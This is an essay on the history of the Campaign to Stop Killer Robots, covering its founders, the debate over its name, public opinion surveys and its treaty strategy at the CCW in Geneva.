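# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Its Name

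## How the coalition and its name came about, 2007–2013

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks an international treaty against weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own. Seven NGOs formed it in New York in October 2012, and it went public in London in April 2013. Since 2021 it has called itself Stop Killer Robots. Its name came from the press and academic writing, where "killer robots" had been used for about five years. Many of the coalition's founders came from the campaign that won a ban on landmines in the 1990s, and the excitement around the subject in the press and academic writing had at first put them off.

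An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still activates and deploys it, but nobody chooses the particular person or vehicle it hits. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but a crew at a distant console watches the video and gives the order to fire. *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, the Nobel Women's Initiative's profile of one of the founders, makes the same distinction between killer robots and drones, which need a human being to make the decision to kill.

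Specialists describe the same difference using the idea of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if a person must order each strike, "on the loop" if the machine can strike by itself but a supervisor can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it strikes with no human input at all. The campaign's demand concerned weapons with the human out of the loop, which it called "fully autonomous weapons" and said did not yet exist. Some existing weapons are hard to place in these categories. Britain's Ministry of Defence told reporters at the time of the launch that the Royal Navy's Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against missiles, could run in an automatic mode while an operator oversaw the engagement. The British NGO Article 36 warned in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) that militaries already had systems in which the weapon made the final choice of target, and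 that giving such systems freedom of movement would produce killer robots.

### The landmine campaigners

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in October 1992, when six NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, met in New York. Its coordinator was Jody Williams, whom an American veterans' foundation had hired the year before. In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, a study of six disarmament campaigns, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) attribute the campaign's success to presenting mines as a humanitarian disaster rather than an arms-control problem, and to making a total ban its only demand. Campaigners showed pictures of the wounded and counted amputees and lost farmland, while Canada led the diplomacy. States adopted the mine ban treaty in September 1997, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa that December. Williams and the campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

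Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the landmine campaign from 1997, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stephen Goose*, and also worked on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. That protocol is the usual precedent for a pre-emptive ban, which states agree before a weapon is in use. Mary Wareham had helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign and later joined Human Rights Watch. She and Goose then worked on the campaign against cluster munitions, which led to another treaty in 2008. Williams and Goose became principal spokespeople for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Wareham became its first coordinator. It was an open question whether methods that relied on photographs of victims would work against a weapon that had no victims.

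### From Sharkey's warnings to a coalition

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was best known to the British public as a judge on the television series *Robot Wars*. In August 2007, after the United States sent its first armed ground robots to Iraq, he wrote in the Guardian that armies were about to hand decisions over human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) carries an excerpt, in which he calls for international legislation and a code of ethics. Later that year, in *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession*, Sharkey (2007) told computer scientists about armed robot border guards in South Korea and Israel, and added that this was "not terminator-style science fiction but grim reality".

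His objection was mainly technical. He told Scientific American that robots would struggle to tell friend from foe even in ideal conditions. The magazine added that computers could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene, though image-recognition software has long since become able to do so. He therefore proposed a global ban until such weapons could comply with the rules of war. This was a weaker demand than the one the campaign later made, because better machines could end the ban.

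In 2009 Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They needed the backing of an established NGO, but Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, both declined. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts who had followed the issue since 2007, explains in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that disarmament campaigners feared people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up fears from Hollywood films. Richard Moyes, then at a British NGO that had campaigned on landmines, had expressed interest in March 2008 but found little support among his colleagues. As late as spring 2011, no NGO had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

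Scholars disagree about what changed. Carpenter gives most weight to the big organisations. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, raised the legal problems of automated weapons in a speech in September 2011, and Human Rights Watch followed with a report the next year. She argues that once such gatekeepers accept an issue, others join. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the speech too mild to have had that effect. Kellenberger spoke of possible advantages for civilians as well as dangers, and seemed to prefer regulation to a ban. They point instead to competition among campaigners. Moyes and Thomas Nash, the former coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, had set up Article 36 in 2011, and on 5 March 2012 it became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. They argue that Human Rights Watch then moved quickly to avoid leaving others in charge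 of the subject.

The order of events loosely fits that account. Wareham told the two researchers that the idea first appeared in an internal Human Rights Watch memo in October 2011, and that colleagues passed it around "for about a year with no particular urgency". That year ended well after Article 36's announcement, and Wareham does not mention rivalry in the remarks they quote. How the landmine veterans changed the demand once they took it up is easier to show. Regulating autonomy would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of human control, which ICRAC's scientists were trained for, but the NGOs knew how to campaign for a complete ban. "What we do is humanitarian disarmament," Wareham said, meaning campaigns to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people.

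The date of the founding meeting is 19 October 2012 in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the coalition's launch statement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put the meeting on 17 November and give a list of seven founders that leaves out ICRAC. The October date has the better support: it appears in a document that the founders issued six months after the event, and Wareham repeats the month in Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for activists from 2019, where she names Human Rights Watch and ICRAC among the seven. By the launch the steering committee had nine members:

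- five international NGOs: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom;
- four national ones: Mines Action Canada, Britain's Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, and Japan's Association for Aid and Relief.

A month after the New York meeting, on 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The 50-page report was the first full report on the subject by an NGO. Writing that day on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, Carpenter thought it would make a marginal issue central to disarmament work. She also praised the report for separating autonomous weapons from drones, which earlier protests had conflated, and for concentrating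 on the protection of civilians, the argument most likely to reach military lawyers. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) interpreted it as the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, though it would last at most ten years and senior officials could waive it.

### Where the name came from

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, citing their interview with Wareham, credit Jody Williams with coining the term "killer robots". She cannot have been the first to use it, because Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) appeared five years before the campaign existed. In that article, Sparrow asked who would bear responsibility if an autonomous weapon took part in an atrocity. In February 2008 The Register, a British technology news site, used the phrase to make fun of Sharkey in *AI prof* (2008) and promised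 readers a "robopocalypse". Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) lists "March of the killer robots" among Sharkey's own article titles and reports that he had set out to court the media. Williams was still writing of "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons" in April 2011. Perhaps she proposed the shorter phrase to her colleagues, which would reconcile Wareham's memory with the dates.

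The people who chose the name "killer robots" had once refused to take up the issue because it sounded like science fiction. Wareham explained in Nextgov's *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014) that they put the words in the title of the 2012 report "to be provocative and get attention". Campaigners also told Carpenter that ordinary people would understand the name. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, told her it was also a form of self-defence. He said the campaigners had learnt from Tyrion Lannister, the much-insulted dwarf of *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". Since journalists would bring up the films anyway, it was better to mention them first and then turn to real weapons.

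So the choice was deliberate. Wareham's remark is the best evidence, because she was describing a decision of her own organisation, but it concerns the report's title and does not show whether the coalition considered other names for itself. Garlasco was commenting on the campaign. By 2014, when both remarks appeared, the name had already worked well with the press, so the idea of armour may describe what the name came to do better than what anyone planned in 2012.

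The founders took similar care over how they used the phrase "killer robots". In its press release for the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) attributed the phrase to others, writing of future weapons "sometimes called 'killer robots'", and in meetings with governments the campaigners spoke of fully autonomous weapons. According to Good Authority, they also picked a logo of gears and crosshairs and a friendly mascot to weaken the association with Hollywood. Critics still accused them of scaremongering.

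### The launch in London

The two days of opening events began on Monday 22 April 2013, when about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs met at the Human Rights Action Centre to learn about the issue and plan the work, with workshops on law, ethics, technology and messaging. The public launch began the next morning with a news conference at the Frontline Club, a journalists' club in Paddington. Sharkey told reporters there that killer robots were "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons that, once launched, could find and attack targets without further human involvement.

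Reporters then followed the campaigners to Parliament Square, where a talking robot named David Wreckham, a pun on the footballer David Beckham, handed out bumper stickers to tourists at lunchtime. British NGOs finished the stunt by delivering a letter asking the prime minister, David Cameron, to clarify British policy and support a ban. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013), the organisers' own account, places the parliamentary briefing later that afternoon. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Weapons and Protection of Civilians hosted it, and the MP Martin Caton chaired it. Lord West, a retired admiral, called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and wanted it made illegal worldwide. Lord Harris reminded the room to distinguish drones from fully autonomous weapons.

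The campaign presented itself to the press across town from Parliament, and members of both Houses heard a briefing several hours later, so it is imprecise to say that the campaign was launched "at Parliament". The error goes back to advance publicity. Venable, in *Stop The Killer Robots Campaign Hopes To, Well, Stop The Killer Robots*, told readers to expect a launch at the House of Commons, and in the same passage gave drones as an example of the autonomous robots the campaign opposed.

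### The founding claims

The coalition's case in its launch statement relies heavily on the 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The main legal argument concerns distinction, the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians. The campaign argued that robots would lack the judgement and understanding of context needed to do this. In the Campaigner's Kit, the lawyers Bonnie Docherty, who wrote the report, and Matthew Griechen explain that when fighters blend into the population, soldiers cannot rely on uniforms and have to judge people's intentions from their tone of voice, facial expressions or movements.

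Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. There is no formula for this. The test is what a reasonable commander would have judged lawful in the circumstances, and Docherty and Griechen argue that programmers cannot foresee enough circumstances to write that judgement down in advance. On both rules, the coalition was more confident than its source. Human Rights Watch had found that fully autonomous weapons would be "unlikely" to meet the key provisions of the law in the most common battlefield environments of the day. In its launch statement, the coalition said flatly that they "would not meet the requirements of the laws of war". The stronger wording suits a call for a total ban, but it covers every future machine and every setting, including open sea with no civilians.

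The claim about accountability returns to Sparrow's 2007 question of who is to blame if a robot kills unlawfully. It might be the commander, the programmer or one of the many manufacturers, and the campaign saw no clear way to decide. Docherty and Griechen consider the candidates. A commander answers for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, a standard that hardly covers a machine's unforeseeable acts. Manufacturers in the United States are immune from civil suits if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. The robot itself cannot have criminal intent or suffer punishment. They concede that a commander who deployed a robot to commit a crime would still be guilty, so the gap concerns accidents and surprises more than deliberate atrocities.

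In the launch statement, Williams said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line". Unlike the legal claims, this moral objection does not depend on how well the machines perform. The campaign also predicted that governments might go to war more readily if they could fight without risking their own soldiers, and that once one country deployed such weapons, others would feel compelled to follow, in a robotic arms race.

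The campaigners expected these weapons to arrive in the future. Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity* (2012), the campaign's summary of the report, gives a forecast of within 20 to 30 years, or roughly between 2032 and 2042, which Human Rights Watch attributed to "some military and robotics experts". The urgency came from the concern that a ban would be far harder to obtain after governments had invested money in the weapons and written them into their doctrine.

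Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than people do, in which case a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. He reasoned that soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and shoot too early because they want to live. A robot has none of these motives and can hold its fire until it is sure, even if it is destroyed as a result.

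The campaigners replied that feelings restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine could show no compassion for its victims and that an autocrat could turn it on his own people, where human troops might refuse. The campaigners also doubted that a robot would understand enough of what it saw to obey the law. This was a strong objection to the machines of 2013 but a weaker reply to Arkin, who was talking about what robots might become. Sharkey's own early proposal, a ban until the weapons could comply with the law, had allowed for the same possibility. Only the moral objection does not depend on how the technology develops.

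Some supporters of a ban saw the difficulty immediately. A reader named Mark commented on Carpenter's November 2012 post that *Losing Humanity* was full of unsupported assertions about what machines could not do, and that a case built on civilian casualties would lead to codes of conduct and cautious deployment instead of a treaty. He wanted the campaign to be based on a human right not to be killed by a machine's decision. Carpenter answered that experienced campaigners use whichever part of an argument is most likely to persuade their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate limited it to human rights and humanitarian law in any case.

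## The argument over the name and the survey evidence, from 2013

Critics of the name "killer robots" complained that it frightened people, made a serious subject sound silly, and led people to picture walking metal soldiers. The same person is unlikely to find the name both frightening and silly, but each complaint could be true of some audience. The best experimental evidence is about fear, and most of it comes from a single survey of 1,000 Americans in 2013.

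### The complaints and the defence

In February 2013, two months before the campaign launched, Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was "using scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages" about complicated legal, moral and technical questions. Carpenter quotes the passage on Duck of Minerva. The roboticist Ronald Arkin told a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014 that the coalition relied on "pathos" and "hype". He thought machines might one day fight more lawfully than soldiers, and if he is right, fear of them could lead to more civilian deaths.

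The campaign sometimes tried to frighten people. In November 2021 Amnesty International and the coalition released Escape the Scan, a filter for Instagram and Facebook, and advertised it as a "terrifying glimpse of the future of war, policing and border control" (Amnesty International, 2021). But the filter showed real technologies, facial recognition and movement sensors, so it is poor evidence that the name itself frightens people.

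Karlin Lillington thought the name was more likely to make people smile. In *A very serious issue lies behind the ‘killer robots’ mockery*, a 2015 column in The Irish Times, she supported the campaign's aims and agreed that the name won more attention than "autonomous weapons" would have. But she worried that it fixed the issue in people's minds as "a kind of jovial silly season topic", or even made some look forward to a future like their favourite films and games. A reader of Carpenter's blog had made a similar point in 2013, asking why anyone would choose comic-book language that opponents could use to belittle the subject.

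Lillington cited two headlines as evidence. CNET's introduced the campaign with the word "Terminator", and Live Science's described an open letter by AI researchers as a call to ban killer robots "Before They Take Over". The letter's signatories feared that people would use the weapons for acts such as assassinations and ethnic killing, and the letter did not mention robots taking over. The headlines show how editors treated the subject, but not whether readers took it less seriously as a result.

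The complaint about mental pictures has better support. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, describes humanoid robots with guns and red eyes as a standard illustration for articles on the subject and explains how these pictures mislead. They make the weapons look futuristic, although armies already use related technology. They suggest that conscious machines will replace soldiers, although most military plans have people and machines working together. They also evoke a robot uprising, which hides the people who decide to build and use the weapons. Diplomats saw a similar image at an April 2024 conference on regulation in Vienna, where a cut-out of a metallic robot stood at the entrance.

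Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports a ban, met the same confusion in Washington's defence establishment. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder, 2017), he described a very senior Defense Department official who had consulted his experts and reported that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the Terminator films. This is only one anecdote, and the official may have got the idea from the films rather than from the campaign, but he was the kind of person the campaign needed to persuade.

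The case for the name is that people noticed it and understood it at once. In an Atlantic article that Nextgov reprinted in 2014, Rose Eveleth wrote that choosing it was "the smartest thing the movement has done". She cited the researcher Charles Kauffman, who argues that weapons' names have become more demure as the weapons have become more powerful. The United States, for example, called a nuclear missile the Peacekeeper. By that reasoning, "autonomous weapon system" is not a neutral term either, because it does not mention killing.

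Eveleth also found that the campaign's supporters disagreed about what the name covered. Clearpath Robotics, which had just endorsed the campaign, meant a robot that could decide to use lethal force without a human. Human Rights Watch included robots that used any kind of force against people. Wareham said there had been "a push away from" a single definition. Having no single definition made it easier to build a coalition, because a robot manufacturer and a human rights group could join before agreeing on what to ban. However, the drafters of a treaty would have to agree on one.

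### Terminators in the press

The campaign had ruled out the Terminator in its first press release and was still repeating the point in 2014, according to remarks by Wareham that Carpenter quoted in Good Authority. Wareham blamed silly headlines on media that "haven't grown up on this issue yet". The campaign reserved the vivid name for the press and used plain legal terms with diplomats. Carpenter, who attended the Geneva meeting in May 2014, heard no campaigner mention Terminator or RoboCop from the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons. One of them, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the technology.

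Editors chose many of the pictures. The Wall Street Journal covered the Geneva meeting under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*. Academics who wrote opinion pieces told Carpenter they were dismayed by how newspapers had illustrated their articles. A spokesman could do little about it. In Mother Jones' *Lethal Battlefield Robots* (2013), Steve Goose told the reporter to think of "Stealth bombers and armored vehicles—not Terminators", but the magazine ran the interview under a Fox film still with the caption "We're not quite there yet." Some reporters made the same mistake in their text. International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines*, a report on the London launch, attributes a warning about "self-aware" robots to Article 36, although self-awareness was not part of the campaign's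 definition.

In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter concluded that the media and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign's NGOs, did most of the science-fiction framing. That seems right, but the campaigners did not avoid it as strictly as her account implies. The bibliography of her article *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) lists two pieces Wareham published in 2014: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", on Human Rights Watch's. Even the friendly robot from the London launch did not always help. The Irish Times printed a photograph of a robot at that event and called it a mock "killer robot".

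The campaign gave its activists little guidance on pictures. In the social media chapter of its 2019 handbook, Stop Killer Robots told them that posts with pictures perform two to three times better than posts without, and recommended tools for finding and editing images. The chapter has no advice against film stills or humanoid robots. In the 2020 edition, the campaign did warn that scandal and "impending doom" might intrigue an audience but would not inspire it to act, so every message should include some hope and something to do. It also told activists to check a publication's earlier coverage before talking to its reporters, and said they could refuse if the publication was likely to confuse the issue.

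Nadibaidze found that by 2024 many outlets had replaced pictures of humanoid robots with photographs of soldiers, drones or fighter jets. A few outlets that kept the humanoids pointed out in captions that killer robots do not look like that.

### "Slaughterbots"

The best-known attempt to replace the Terminator as the image of killer robots was "Slaughterbots", a film of nearly eight minutes made outside the campaign and released in November 2017. It opens with a chief executive on stage presenting his company's new product, a palm-sized drone with face recognition and an explosive charge. The drone blows open a mannequin's skull.

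Russell says that he had the idea for the film and wrote a one-page outline, that a production company turned it into a script that kept little of his original, and that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, paid. MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film ‘Slaughterbots’* identifies the company as Space Digital. The director, Stewart Sugg, also names the institute as the client on his website. When the institute released a sequel in December 2021, Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, described the original as the institute's own. shortfil.ms' *Slaughterbots*, an entry on a short-film site, is vaguer, crediting the commission to "a coalition of AI researchers and advocacy organizations", which a reader could easily take to mean the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The confusion probably arose because, as Sugg's website notes, the campaign hosted the event at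 the UN in Geneva where Russell showed the film.

Russell wanted to explain a danger that the image of humanoid robots obscures. Each remotely controlled drone needs a pilot, so the number of pilots limits the size of an attack. If no one has to guide each weapon, a buyer can launch as many as he can afford, and even a cheap weapon that works only half the time becomes a weapon of mass destruction. The film therefore dealt well with the complaint about mental pictures, but it was still frightening. Crowder told Russell that he would not show it to his ten-year-old son. The filmmakers also struggled to name the weapons. They kept saying "drones", which annoyed American officials who did not want their piloted aircraft drawn into the treaty talks. They went through ten or fifteen names before choosing one that was no gentler than "killer robots".

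### Does the name frighten people?

Carpenter tested McNeal's charge in May 2013 by putting two questions to 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. In the first, she asked how they felt about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half read a version in dry military language about autonomous weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". In the second, she asked whether they supported a campaign against such weapons. She called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" for 500 people and "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" for the other 500.

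The wording made almost no difference, and the gaps between the groups were within the margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons and supported a campaign against them under either description, and nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed the weapons. Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever name is used.

How large an effect could the survey have missed? Suppose that about half of each group opposes the weapons. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 is then

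√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96, for the usual 95 per cent confidence, gives about 6.2 points. Nobody can tell a gap smaller than about six points from chance in a survey of this size. If the name raised opposition by four points, Carpenter would probably have missed it, and to pick out a gap of three points she would have needed more than 2,000 people in each group. A very large effect would almost certainly have shown up. So the name did not create the majority against the weapons, but it may have added a little to it.

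The exact phrase "killer robots" also appeared only in the question about the campaign. By then everyone had answered a question describing the weapons, so the name had less chance to influence their views. Carpenter's result is good evidence about the phrase "lethal robots" but somewhat weaker evidence about the campaign's name.

She tested the influence of films in the same survey. She asked half of the respondents which Hollywood films they had seen, including *The Terminator*, before asking their views on the weapons, and the other half afterwards. Neither having seen the film nor being reminded of it first made a significant difference to their views. When asked why, most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement, accountability for mistakes, and the danger of tyranny.

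Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in International Studies Quarterly in 2018 and explained it for general readers in Good Authority. They again found no general effect of the name or of asking about films first. This is almost certainly not a second confirmation, because they appear to have applied better statistics to the same 1,000 answers. The sample size and the split between film questions before and after match the 2013 survey, and they refer to an "earlier exploratory analysis" with the same result.

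Young and Carpenter's new finding was that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, especially when they had answered the film questions first. The order of the questions was randomized, but the number of films people had watched was not, so fans may differ from other people in other ways that affect their views on weapons. The heaviest viewers were also a small part of the sample. Still, the result partly supports the critics, because reminders of science fiction may increase opposition, though only among people who already know a lot of it.

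The experiment has a deeper limitation, which Jason Millar and AJung Moon, who study the ethics of robots, call "Terminator Bias" in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*. They argue that people who know nothing about autonomous weapons will recall the killer robots of popular culture when a pollster asks about the weapons without explaining them properly. If so, both halves of Carpenter's sample may have pictured the same robots, and changing the words could not have made much difference. Comparing people who had seen *The Terminator* with those who had not solves only part of this problem, because the second group had probably seen the headlines. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes a book by the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wonders how different the debate would be if James Cameron had never made the films, a question that a survey of people who grew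 up with them cannot answer.

Carpenter's wording questions also didn't measure blame, which the word "robot" might affect more than it affects fear. Millar and Moon describe an experiment in which people chatted with a sociable robot called Robovie, which then wrongly refused them a $20 prize. Half of them thought Robovie was conscious, and they held it more accountable than a vending machine, though less than a person. If calling a weapon a robot has even a weak similar effect, the campaign's name works against its own argument that people must answer for killings.

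### Necessity and the public conscience

Public opinion matters legally as well as politically in this debate. Under the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. The campaign cites polls as evidence that the public conscience rejects autonomous weapons.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, challenged that use of polls. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he reported an experiment that varied what people were told before they gave their views. He told some that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons and others that they were not, and he also varied whether he said the weapons would protect American troops. People who got no such information mostly opposed the weapons,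 as in Carpenter's survey. Support rose when he presented the weapons as necessary. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offended the public conscience.

Carpenter replied within weeks in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She objected that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. If she had told people about robots that went haywire and slaughtered civilians, she wrote, Horowitz "would have been the first to cry foul". She argued that conscience also concerns what people think is right, and that he had asked only what they thought was useful.

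Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, and he expected such scenarios to increase that opposition. He thought it worth knowing how easily people's views shift, because most people know little about autonomous weapons and will form their views as politicians and campaigners argue. In a longer version of the reply, he also questioned the distinction between what is right and what is useful, since someone who accepts a weapon because it would spare civilians may well be giving a moral reason.

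The two surveys largely measured different things. Carpenter's is better evidence of what Americans thought before hearing any arguments, while Horowitz's is better evidence of how firmly they held those views. Horowitz used a convenience sample, so the size of the shift he found cannot be applied to the whole country, but he assigned the scenarios at random, which makes the direction of the effect believable. Millar and Moon caution that people asked whether their government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism could answer without knowing what one is, because they know what they think of terrorism. Some of Horowitz's respondents may likewise have been expressing a wish to protect soldiers.

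Horowitz did not vary the name, but his result suggests that a government arguing that it needed the weapons was a greater threat to the campaign than critics of its vocabulary were.

### The Ipsos poll and later experiments

The campaign's most quoted figure comes from a poll it commissioned from Ipsos, a market research company, in December 2018. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and 22 per cent supported it. The campaign publicised the result as 61 per cent opposing "killer robots", but respondents had answered a question that used the technical term, so the campaign's name cannot explain the majority.

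Such polls could influence politicians. In the 2019 handbook, Willem Staes of Pax Christi Flanders describes a YouGov survey in which 60 per cent of Belgians wanted their government to support a ban. A strong majority of each party's voters agreed, and Staes writes that this was "a real game-changer" with members of parliament because they cared more about their voters' views than about the details of the subject.

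Researchers have since varied the weapon and its circumstances more than the words. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), published in Security Studies, tested how concerns such as accidents and responsibility affected support by giving 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on Americans, varying how much the machine did by itself and measuring support, trust, and the blame that fell on drone operators when civilians died. Neither study tested the name. Neither Carpenter nor Horowitz tested pictures, although the complaint about humanoid robots is mainly about pictures. Showing half of a sample a metal skeleton and the other half a small drone would be an inexpensive first test.

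Surveys of the public cannot show how the name affects diplomats, soldiers or news coverage. Most of the military personnel in Carpenter's 2013 survey opposed the weapons, but that does not show whether officers stop listening when they hear "killer robots". Carpenter thought that the name affected coverage, and campaigners told her that engaging the media had always been the name's main purpose. But nobody can compare that coverage with what the campaign would have received under another name, and reporters had been writing about killer robots for years before the launch. Wareham believed that the name put direct pressure on diplomats, because "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot". If she was right, the effect would appear in what states said and did in Geneva.

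## The landmine model in Geneva and the 2021 change of name, 2014–2022

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which states can add protocols on weapons they consider inhumane. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice one state can block a decision that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) quotes a UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority".

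### The plan and the delay

The campaign against autonomous weapons based its plan on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, which had both begun at the CCW and then left it. In this plan, campaigners stigmatise a weapon so that governments become ashamed to defend it, and use the CCW's meetings in Geneva to find sympathetic states. If the talks stall, one of those states invites the others to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, under rules that do not let opponents block it.

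*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how this worked for landmines once Canada took the lead. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute, and the negotiators finished in 14 months. China, India and Russia stayed away. Campaigners accept such absences because a strong stigma can restrain even governments that never sign. Rosert and Sauer credit the treaty with almost ending the use, production and sale of the mines, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it in 2025 and 2026, citing national security, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2026).

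The campaign against killer robots stayed in the CCW much longer than its predecessors. The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. Carpenter pointed out in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that the landmine campaigners left after one failed conference, which ended in 1996, and the cluster munition campaigners left after another in 2006. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots stayed after the 2016 conference and was still there in December 2021, when members at the next conference agreed on little more than further talks.

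Carpenter blamed the delay partly on Covid-19, which had kept diplomats and campaigners from meeting informally. She also thought the harm was still speculative, no great power was leading the effort, and campaigners disagreed about what was wrong with the weapons. The pandemic cannot explain the delay before 2020. The 2016 conference had also given campaigners some reason to wait by replacing informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, although that group could only discuss the subject and report on it.

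Just before the group first met, Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) had identified a bigger obstacle in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, which was that autonomous weapons might be too useful to give up. By the 1990s newer technology could do most of what landmines did, so most armed forces could give them up without losing much. Autonomous weapons might defend a ship against a swarm of missiles or keep fighting after a radio link fails, and governments are wary of giving up something their rivals may have. They also noted that states had agreed to ban landmines before settling on a definition, but that "autonomous weapon" could cover so much that the definition would almost certainly have to come first.

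The campaign had been threatening to leave the CCW since at least 2019. That June, Human Rights Watch (2019) warned delegates that states keen on a treaty would "move down another path" with the campaign, and in November Human Rights Watch (2019) passed on the campaign's call for negotiations at the CCW "or elsewhere". But NGOs cannot convene a treaty conference. They needed a government to host and pay for one, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, and none had come forward.

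### Rosert and Sauer's critique

Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was copying its predecessors too closely. They were sympathetic critics who wanted a binding treaty, and Sauer belonged to ICRAC, the scientists' group that helped found the campaign. They compared its strategy with those of the successful campaigns for the landmine ban, which states negotiated outside the CCW, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states negotiated inside it. In each case they examined how campaigners described the weapon (issue-related factors), whom they recruited and pressured (actor-related factors), and which forum they used and its rules (institution-related factors).

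The laser ban is the more encouraging precedent because it was pre-emptive. A ban had made little progress in the 1970s, when diplomats classed lasers as future weapons and worried more about napalm. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects of blinding. It relied on expertise rather than publicly shaming governments. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one, but it also got a narrow text. France and Germany had wanted to forbid blinding as a method of war, but the final protocol covers only weapons designed to blind permanently.

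Both earlier campaigns had a simple message. The campaign against blinding lasers warned that people would lose their sight, which anyone can imagine. The landmine campaigners showed pictures of the wounded and cited studies that cast doubt on the military value of mines.

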